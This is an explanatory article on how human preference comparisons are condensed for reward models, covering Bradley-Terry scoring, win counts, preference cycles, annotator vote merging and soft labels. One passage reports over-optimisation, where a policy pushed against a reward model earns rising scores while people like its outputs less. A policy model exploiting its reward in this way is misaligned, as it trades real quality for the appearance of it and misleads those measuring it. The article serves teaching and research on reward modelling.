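# Condensing human preference data for reward models, and what the summary keeps

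## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the ways of condensing preference data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers of language models rely on such scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Picking the better of two answers is far easier, so developers pay people to do it many thousands of times. Each choice produces a pairwise comparison, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to fit these comparisons, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that earn high scores.

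Much of what annotators express never reaches the policy. Developers average several people's answers into one, discard ties, often ignore how strongly someone felt, and fit a single score for everybody. Some researchers replace the whole dataset with a page of written principles. These ways of condensing preference data differ a good deal in what they keep.

### From the annotator's screen to the policy

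*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail how labelers judged summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI was training models to write. Labelers first read candidate summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. They then compared two summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The web page they used also had room for an explanation.

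Of the data collected, the training loss used only the post, the two summaries and a label for the preferred summary. The team used the confidence ratings to select reliable comparisons for choosing among trained reward models. Filtering the training data in the same way lowered accuracy, because low-confidence labels still helped, though less than the others.

The reward model itself began as a copy of a language model that could already summarise, with an added layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses a and b, with r for the score, it reads:

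P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function or sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If a scores 3 and b scores 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that people will choose a about 88% of the time. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

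loss = − average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

In the example, the loss on that comparison is about 0.13 if the annotator chose a and about 2.13 if they chose b, so the loss is much higher when a confident prediction is wrong than when it is right.

Statisticians first worked out the theory of pairwise comparisons for settings like tournaments, where each player has its own strength. Ford established in 1957 when the results of the games are enough to determine those strengths. Reward modelling is harder because a single network has to score every prompt and response, including those that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the classical guarantees therefore do not carry over directly.

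Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

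### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Take any reward model and add a constant c(x) to all of its scores for one prompt, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. In every comparison the constant appears twice and cancels:

(r(x,a) + c(x)) − (r(x,b) + c(x)) = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Responses that score 3 and 1 fit the data as well as responses that score 103 and 101. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot show whether a score of 3 on a medical question is better or worse than a score of 2 on a request for a poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns for this reason against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device. Developers often fix a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues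 shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but a single shift removes only one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts as arbitrary as before.

For training a policy, the freedom is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

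Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt multiplies each response's term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The constant causes problems when someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, as developers do when they filter training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied that case and found that reward models' scores are more informative across prompts than the pairwise loss requires. For each of six open reward models, they kept the 30% of responses it scored highest from a pool that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve separately generated responses, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell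 for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three trained purely on pairwise preferences. So the offsets between prompts held useful information. A plausible reason is that one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good and bad answers to one also shifts its scores on others. This information is still a by-product of training, and in a matched test, a small model trained to reproduce the human ratings, including each prompt's average, selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley-Terry model selected.

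### What a record holds and what reaches training

A full record of one comparison can contain the prompt, both responses, the winner, the strength of the preference, the reason for it, the annotator's identity and the time taken. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a dataset built at NVIDIA from the answers of more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair. Each person rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or declared neither valid, and justified the choice in one or two sentences.

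The team then kept the three answers closest together, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used to train the reward models. Each remaining pair had a winner and a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. The loss used m only as a multiplier, so a "much better" pair counted as much as three "slightly better" ones. It did not use the annotators' reasons or identities.

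Many projects keep even less than this. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that early work at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. This discarded the strength of each preference, which would have been useful. In an earlier experiment, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained the same base model with and without preference strength. The plain Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with a known better response, while multiplying the loss by the preference strength, m, gave 92.7%. Training the model to separate the two scores by at least roughly m brought no overall gain.

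Knowing the strength of people's preferences helps predict the results of comparisons nobody made. Someone who strongly prefers A to C, but only slightly prefers A to B, probably prefers B to C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer strength from how long people take to decide, on the theory that quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. Because some people are slower than others, the method ranks response times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons. In simulations, it matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. Simulated response times are more favorable to the method than real ones, though, so the saving may be smaller with actual annotators.

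Results with written reasons are less encouraging. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a model to write out the annotator's reason before naming the winner. It scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for the same design trained to name only the winner. The experiment used reasons only as text to imitate, so it provides little evidence about whether they would help in another form.

### Summaries and sufficient statistics

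From here on, a summary means anything smaller than the raw comparisons that takes their place, whether numbers, text or a selection of the comparisons. Statistics has an exact definition of a summary that loses nothing, which can be illustrated with a coin.

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets six heads. If the tosses are independent and each has the same chance p of landing heads, then each sequence with six heads has probability p⁶(1 − p)⁴. There are 210 such sequences, and once we know that six tosses landed heads, all 210 are equally likely whatever p is. The number of heads therefore keeps all the information about p that the full sequence contains. A summary with this property is called a sufficient statistic for p.

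Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the model. Suppose the owner swapped the coin for a different one after the sixth toss. Six heads followed by four tails would be a strong hint of the swap, but the count "six out of ten" loses that order. Similarly, win totals can be sufficient for estimating the scores if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but useless for checking whether it is true.

Preference data can be summarized in several ways. Counts record how often each response won and lost. A merged label combines several annotators' answers to one comparison into a single verdict or into the share of votes each response received. A single reward for all annotators treats their choices as if one person had made them. A user profile is a short description of one person's preferences, written as a list of numbers or as text, that the reward model takes as input along with the prompt. Principles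 and rubrics put the criteria into words. A principle is a sentence such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", and a rubric is a structured set of criteria that a judge (a language model prompted to compare or score responses) can apply. A subset keeps some comparisons whole and discards the rest.

### Why people condense

The most practical reason to condense preference data is cost. Lambert says that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that developers probably spend millions on data they never use in a final model. A summary that needs only a few comparisons, or that shows which ones were worth buying, saves money at the most expensive step.

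People's choices are also noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how people want assistants to use remembered information, reports that ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response only 68.0% of the time. If we set ties aside and treat the two sessions as independent draws from unchanged preferences, even a perfect predictor could match at most 80% of single choices. The sample is tiny, but it gives an idea of how much of a raw record may be chance. Merging answers removes some of this noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labelers' answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

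Privacy is another reason to condense preference data. A person's choices among answers about health, religion or money can reveal a lot about them, especially when stored with an annotator number and a written explanation. Counts and merged labels leave out who chose what, whereas a user profile concentrates personal information in a short summary. But releasing only averages prevents outsiders from studying how individual annotators differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that the HelpSteer2 dataset had this limitation at first, until NVIDIA added the annotators' separate answers.

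Finally, people may want to read what a model has been taught. The 40,476 records of HelpSteer3-Preference contain roughly 240 million characters of prompts and responses, too many for a person to read through. A reward model is smaller but no easier to read, but a person can check and dispute a list of a dozen principles.

### Three tests of a summary

The simplest test of a summary is how well it predicts comparisons that were not used to make it. The share it predicts correctly is its reconstruction accuracy. Because human judgments are noisy, even a good summary will score well below 100%, so its accuracy is best compared with how often people agree with one another or with their own earlier judgments. The accuracy of a full dataset also rises slowly with its size. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling added only about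 1.1 percentage points.

A summary of preference data should also carry over to new prompts, preferably of a kind not in the original data. The reward models for Reddit posts did this fairly well. On summaries of news articles, which they had never seen in training, the larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

Optimisation is the hardest test of a reward model, because training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting point. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but further drift led to over-optimisation, in which the predicted quality kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the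 reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Wang and colleagues trained policies with three reward models and compared them on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The reward model trained on their multilingual data was the most accurate on the benchmark RM-Bench, at 82.4%, but its policy scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard. An older reward model was 70.7% accurate, and its policy scored 80.7. The reward model trained on English and code data was 79.9% accurate and produced the best policy, which scored 87.0. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the reward models may not account for the whole gap.

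## What win counts and scores keep

A tally of wins shows how often people chose each response, but not which other responses it beat. The tally and the number of times people compared each pair are still enough to estimate the scores if the Bradley-Terry model holds and every response has its own score.

### Why wins are enough under Bradley-Terry

Take several responses to one prompt and let each have a score of its own, free to take any value. Written out, the Bradley-Terry probability that response i beats response j is e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)). Its logarithm is

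log P(i beats j) = rᵢ − log(e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

Only the winner's score, rᵢ, depends on the outcome, because the other term is the same whichever response wins. Summing over all the comparisons gives the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset:

log-likelihood = Σ wᵢ rᵢ − Σ mᵢⱼ log(e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

Here wᵢ is the number of wins of response i, and mᵢⱼ is the number of times people compared i with j. The outcomes affect the formula only through the win counts. Two datasets with the same win and comparison counts are therefore equally probable under every set of scores, so the two kinds of counts together are a sufficient statistic. The summary has to keep the comparison counts because ten wins in 12 comparisons are different evidence from ten wins in 40, and because the strength of the opponents matters.

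Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero shows which scores fit best. They are the ones for which each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

wᵢ = Σ mᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over the rivals j

The converse also holds. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a proof that Bühlmann and Huber published in 1963. The proof assumes that each item has a strength, that comparisons are independent, and that the win counts are sufficient for the strengths. If A once beat B, B once beat C and C once beat A, reversing those three results takes one win from each item and gives it another. The tally doesn't change, so the likelihood must not change either. This requires the log odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) to add up to zero around the loop, which leads to the Bradley-Terry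 model. Anyone who treats a tally of wins as a full account of the data has therefore assumed Bradley-Terry, perhaps unintentionally.

Another argument uses only the totals. Many different sets of win probabilities would produce the same expected wins. *To stay discovered* (2018) explains that the set with the highest entropy, roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the totals, has the Bradley-Terry form. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce, whose theory of choice leads to the same model, doubted whether maximising entropy was a suitable principle for human choices.

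Under the assumption, n − 1 free scores replace the n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities for n items (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For ten responses, this reduces 45 numbers to nine.

### A cycle that the tally erases

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 7 of 10 comparisons. Each response then wins 7 times against one rival and 3 times against the other.

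| | A against B | B against C | C against A | Wins of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | 7–3 | 7–3 | 7–3 | 10, 10, 10 |
| No preferences | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–5 | 10, 10, 10 |

The tallies are identical, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score in both cases and predicts 50% for every pair. If the preferences are stable, someone with the full table could predict 70% of future choices correctly, compared with 50% for someone with only the scores. Testing whether the cycle is due to chance also requires the full table. A standard likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

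Even a careful person can produce a cycle when judging by several criteria. Suppose the responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for brevity; and C, A, B for friendliness. If the person picks whichever response in a pair is better on two of the three criteria, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Splitting the data into scores and cycles

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, a method for measuring how much of the data a set of scores leaves out. HodgeRank starts with one number for each compared pair, such as the percentage of people who chose the first response minus the percentage who chose the second. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The differences between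 the fitted scores are the score part of the data, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

For example, suppose A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 30, and A and C tie, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The best scores put A 10 points above B and B 10 points above C, so A is 20 points above C. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 20 points. The two parts add up to the original margins of 30, 30 and 0. The squares of the original margins sum to 1,800, of which the score part accounts for 600 and the cyclic part for 1,200. In the 7-to-3 cycle above, the score part is zero.

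Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge how reliable the ranking is. They also divide the cyclic part into two kinds of inconsistency. Some inconsistencies occur within triangles, where people compared all three pairs. Others occur around longer loops even though every triangle is consistent, which can happen only if some pairs were never compared. When the inconsistencies are mostly in triangles, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may mean little, but the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th can still be trusted. In their example, gourmets might have no settled order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all prefer the more expensive group. A developer could store the size of the cyclic part beside the scores as a single extra number.

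### Rewards that depend on features

A linear reward is the simplest way to score responses that nobody has compared. Each response gets a list of numerical features φ(x,y), and its score is a weighted sum of them, r(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y). Springall proposed this version of Bradley-Terry in 1973, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features.

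For comparison k, let dₖ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let tₖ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

log-likelihood = θ · (Σ tₖ dₖ) − Σ log(1 + e^(θ · dₖ))

The labels appear only in the bracketed vector, which has one entry per feature regardless of the number of comparisons. The remaining sum contains no labels, but computing it requires every dₖ, so the summary must also keep the list of compared pairs. The tally of wins is a special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others.

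Opposite choices can also produce the same vector. For example, suppose the features are length in hundreds of words and the number of sources cited. In the first of three comparisons, the first response is 100 words longer. In the second, it cites one more source. In the third, it is 100 words longer and cites one more source. Ana chooses the first response in the first two comparisons and rejects it in the third, so her vector is (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1). Ben makes the opposite choice every time, and his vector is also (1,1). Ana likes extra length and extra sources separately but not together, while Ben likes them only together. A linear reward can't represent either preference, and the two can't be told apart from the vector.

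This kind of condensing may not save space. Each label takes one bit, so 10,000 labels take less space than a vector with several thousand precise entries. The texts, or their features, take up most of the space, and those have to be kept.

### Neural rewards and single comparisons

In a neural reward model, training changes the features as well as the weights on them. The part of the log-likelihood that contains the labels becomes

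Σ tₖ (r_θ(first response) − r_θ(second response))

and θ no longer comes out of the sum. Each comparison contributes its own function of the network's parameters. For two different sets of labels on the same pairs to carry the same information about θ, their sums would have to differ by a constant for every setting of the network. If the network can change the score gap in one comparison while leaving the other gaps alone, only identical labels satisfy that condition. No summary of fixed size is then sufficient, because each new comparison adds something that the earlier totals cannot hold. An exception arises when developers freeze the network and train only its last layer, since the reward is then linear in the frozen features.

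Win counts add almost no information to most reward-model data. A dataset for training reward models often has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once and its win count, one or zero, repeats the label. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. By contrast, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. That is an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model.

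Fitting an unconstrained score to each response would also fail on such data. Fang and colleagues explain that a response that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. A cycle also cannot appear when a prompt has only two responses. Inconsistencies appear only if the reward model treats pairs from different prompts as similar.

The assumption that similar texts deserve similar scores therefore makes the scores usable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features and training comes close enough to the best fit. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. The main factor in the error bound shrinks like n^(−a/(a+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number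 of features and a is a measure of smoothness. With a = 10 and d = 1,000, ten times as much data would reduce that factor by only about 2%. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the long run, but we can't use it to explain why reward models work with the amounts of data developers have.

### What training finds when no scores fit

Developers train Bradley-Terry reward models whether or not people's choices fit the assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when scores can represent the data and what training produces when they cannot. They start from the probability that y wins when people compare y with y′ on prompt x. Scores can reproduce all of these probabilities exactly when there is a positive number h(x,y) for every response such that

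(chance that y beats y′) / (chance that y′ beats y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y′)

The score is then the logarithm of h. The 7-to-3 cycle fails this test. Multiplying the equations around the loop gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7, on the left, but 1 on the right, because each h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to construct data that always pass, in which the winner and loser for each prompt are drawn independently from two different distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. A developer can do this by pairing outputs from a good generator with outputs from a bad one, but the score then measures which generator probably wrote the response, and people may care about other things.

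Pairs in which someone has edited a bad response into a good one strongly violate the independence condition. Pukdee and colleagues take this as a sign that scores may not fit, but it isn't proof. If people choose between two randomly drawn responses exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, scores fit perfectly even though the winner and the loser are generally not independent.

When no scores fit, training with unlimited data finds the closest set of scores that the reward model can represent. Pukdee and colleagues prove this by rewriting the usual loss as a constant plus a multiple of

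average over compared pairs of KL(true win probability, predicted win probability)

The average weights each pair by how often people compared it, so the best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons the developer chose to collect. In the balanced 7-to-3 cycle, all three scores were equal. Suppose people's preferences stay the same, but the developer collects 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, and only 10 of C with A. The best-fitting scores now put A about 0.63 above B and B about 0.63 above C. These scores imply that people choose A over C 78% of the time, when people actually choose C 70% of the time.

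Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, and the results agreed with it. They constructed two sets of preferences that had the same closest scores, but scores could reproduce only the first set exactly. They trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each set, and in both cases the learned scores moved towards the shared target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but was still 6.6 points for the second. More data helps a reward model approach the closest scores, but it cannot remove the error that remains when no scores fit the preferences exactly. The speed of the approach depends on the gaps between scores and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

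### When an even split says little

Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that when people split 50–50 on a pair of responses, the responses may not be equally good, and the pair may not be a good place to spend an annotation budget. The reason for spending it there is that, under Bradley-Terry, a single label carries the most information about the score gap when the outcome is hardest to predict. But two medical answers might differ by a dangerous dosing error that takes ten minutes to check. Annotators who spend one minute will split evenly, even though they would agree if they noticed the error.

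Xing's model describes the log odds of a choice as

log odds = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in reward the person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number that varies from pair to pair, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If attention and default are both zero, each label is a fair coin toss, with the highest possible entropy, one bit, and no information about the true gap.

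When attention is low but above zero, comparing two responses takes more labels, because the information each label gives about the gap shrinks with the square of attention. Suppose someone wants to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error, knows that the true gap is 1 but not its direction, and there is no default. Xing's lower bound is four labels when attention is 1 and 325 when it is 0.1.

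Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice the gap between B and C much more easily than the other gaps. In one version, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair. Yet with 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. These preferences contain a cyclic part in the HodgeRank sense, although the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

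Collecting more of the same labels does not solve the problem. Xing shows that, for any set of rewards, some choice of defaults and attention levels reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Extra measurements, such as response time, might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. This supports the idea behind ResponseRank, though judging angles is much simpler than judging text.

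Xing also estimates how much predictive information any single score must discard. For preferences that are not too strong, the loss in nats is about one eighth of the average squared log odds in the cyclic part. In the balanced 7-to-3 cycle, all of the log odds are cyclic and equal to log(7/3), or 0.85, so the estimated loss is 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits, per comparison. The exact loss is 0.12 bits.

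Real data gave a much smaller figure. Xing analyzed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes among 32 language models, leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, significantly more than the average of about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, close to the 0.0038 that the formula predicts, and part of that loss was sampling noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value for the cyclic part to 0.06. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so the cycles may have nothing to do with attention.

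### Models that drop the single score

One alternative to scores is a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the chance that people would choose the first response. It can represent the 7-to-3 cycle exactly because its estimates for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking.

Without a score, a policy has no highest reward to aim for. According to Xing, work on these models instead uses the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to produce the response people prefer. In the cyclic example, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, since that mixture wins half its comparisons against any rival. In Xing's reversed ranking, the equilibrium is always to give A, because A beats both alternatives. The general preference model therefore picks the right winner, while the score model picks B.

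A general preference model cannot recover the right winner when most annotators chose wrongly out of inattention or habit. If most of them overlook the dosing error and prefer the dangerous answer for its confident tone, a model that accurately reproduces their choices will pick it too. General preference models are also less convenient, because ranking 16 candidate responses takes only 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Fang and colleagues describe methods that need less data because they assume some structure in the table of win probabilities, though a weaker structure than a single score for each item.

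How much developers would gain by dropping scores depends on how cyclic people's preferences are. The Chatbot Arena result suggests a small gain for ranking whole language models. The gain could be different for ranking responses to a single prompt. Measuring cycles among those responses would take many judgments on three or more of them, and datasets with one comparison per prompt do not contain such judgments.

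## Turning several annotators' answers into one label

Many preference datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair of responses. The usual training loss takes one label per pair, so developers first merge the judgments. The method they choose can change the label or remove the pair from the data.

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B on a scale from +3 (A is much better) to −3 (B is much better), with no option for a tie. They answer +3, +1, +1, −2 and −2.

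| Method | What enters training | What the method drops |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins | The 3–2 split and the strength of each preference |
| Average of all five answers | +0.2, which rounds to a tie | The split, and the whole pair if the developer discards ties |
| Average of the three closest answers | A wins with strength 2 | Both votes for B |
| Soft label | 60% for A | The strength of each preference |

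All four methods also drop the annotators' identities. Majority voting produces a hard label, which records only the winning response, while a soft label records the share of annotators who chose each response.

### When a majority beats a single annotator

Majority voting is standard practice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a paper on disagreement between annotators. Suppose one response really is better and five annotators each choose it 80% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them are right is

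10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. Three annotators would cut it to about 10%.

Majority voting tends to improve accuracy less in practice than in theory. Three independent labelers who are each right 72% of the time should produce a correct majority 81% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' merged labels matched the researchers' answers only 77% of the time. One reason is that the researchers were an imperfect standard. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons but only 65% on the hardest. Voting also helps little on pairs where each person's choice is close to random.

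Voting helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident tone misleads everyone on 10% of pairs, and on the rest each annotator is independently right 89% of the time. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is now right only 89% of the time, and adding more annotators could never raise that above 90%. Several annotators deliberately sabotaging the labels would also break the assumption of independence. If most people overlook a problem, voting is less accurate than asking one annotator. When each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing the better response, a majority of five chooses it 32% of the time.

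The order of the responses can also cause a shared error. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Collecting more votes would not remove such a bias, but randomising the order for each annotator would cancel it out on average.

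### When several answers are acceptable

The argument for voting also assumes that one response is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts for which that assumption is doubtful. They drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models respond to each of 107 prompts. Three participants from a group of 20 Malaysians then marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason for each judgment. They could accept as many responses as they liked.

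On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three participants. Choosing a single winner would discard the other accepted responses. For example, people asked when Malaysia became independent might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure shows that participants were often willing to accept several responses, but it does not show that the acceptances reflected distinct and coherent points of view. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged (65%). If each acceptance were an independent random event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues also reported that response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although the three had majority support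 on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, respectively. Because 44 prompts had no unique winner, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may account for much of A's apparent lead.

The participants' reasons are more informative. On a prompt about a village proverb, all three accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. An annotator can find both responses acceptable and still prefer one, and a reward model can give two good responses similar scores. But a hard label pushes those scores apart, even when the annotators would have been happy with either response.

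### Averaging ratings

Averaging can keep information about how strongly people felt. HelpSteer2-Preference used a scale like the one in the example above. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest of up to five answers and averaged them, as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest answers were more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

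These rules left only pairs in which the three closest answers favoured the same response. The scale has no zero, so the only opposing answers within two points of each other are +1 and −1. Any mixture of three such answers averages one third of a point in one direction, which rounds to zero, and such pairs were removed. The first step had already removed the answer of any fourth or fifth annotator who favoured the other response.

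Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 for the raw answers to 0.88 after filtering. Most of this rise is expected because filtering removed disagreements, so it is little evidence that the remaining labels are right.

Before choosing between the responses, the same annotators had rated each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so Wang and colleagues could compare the ratings with the choices. The difference between two responses' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. But the choices reflected smaller differences than the ratings did. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the merged preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

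A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the Bradley-Terry model that used the strength of preference (92.7%). Training first on ratings and then on choices raised the score to 93.7%, which suggests that each kind of data contained information the other lacked. But people rated the responses just before comparing them, so the experiment cannot show how ratings and choices from separate groups of people would compare.

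Ratings also have a fixed meaning, from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can use predicted ratings to filter responses across different prompts. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry scores of the team's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

### What soft labels keep

Suppose a share p of the annotators chose A over B, and let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Training with a soft label uses the loss

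loss = − p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best score gap is d = log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is log(6/4), or about 0.41, for a 6–4 split and log 9, or about 2.20, for a 9–1 split. Majority voting gives both pairs the same hard label. The loss for that label, −log σ(d), keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap stays finite only because of the other training data and because training stops.

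Overconfidence on the 6–4 pair can greatly increase the reward model's loss. If the model predicts that people will choose A 95% of the time when they do so 60% of the time, its expected loss on the next choice is 1.23. Predicting 60% would give a loss of 0.67, and even predicting 50% would give only 0.69.

A soft label still omits the number of votes, so two votes out of three get the same label as 20 out of 30, even though they are weaker evidence. Small groups also produce extreme labels by chance, and a unanimous vote makes the soft label identical to a hard one. If 60% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, including the 6% of cases in which they all choose B.

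*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on four datasets. People judged the responses in three of them, and ten existing reward models served as the annotators in the fourth. The team discarded pairs on which annotators were evenly split, trained Llama models of three sizes, and tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

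Across four datasets and two benchmarks, the smallest model was more accurate with majority labels in five cases and with soft labels in two, with one tie. But soft labels gave it a better Brier score in seven of the eight cases, though one of those differences was negligible. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. For the largest model, trained on the MultiPref dataset, soft labels improved both measures on RewardBench. Its accuracy was 72.6% with soft labels and 69.0% with majority labels, and its Brier scores were 0.20 and 0.24.

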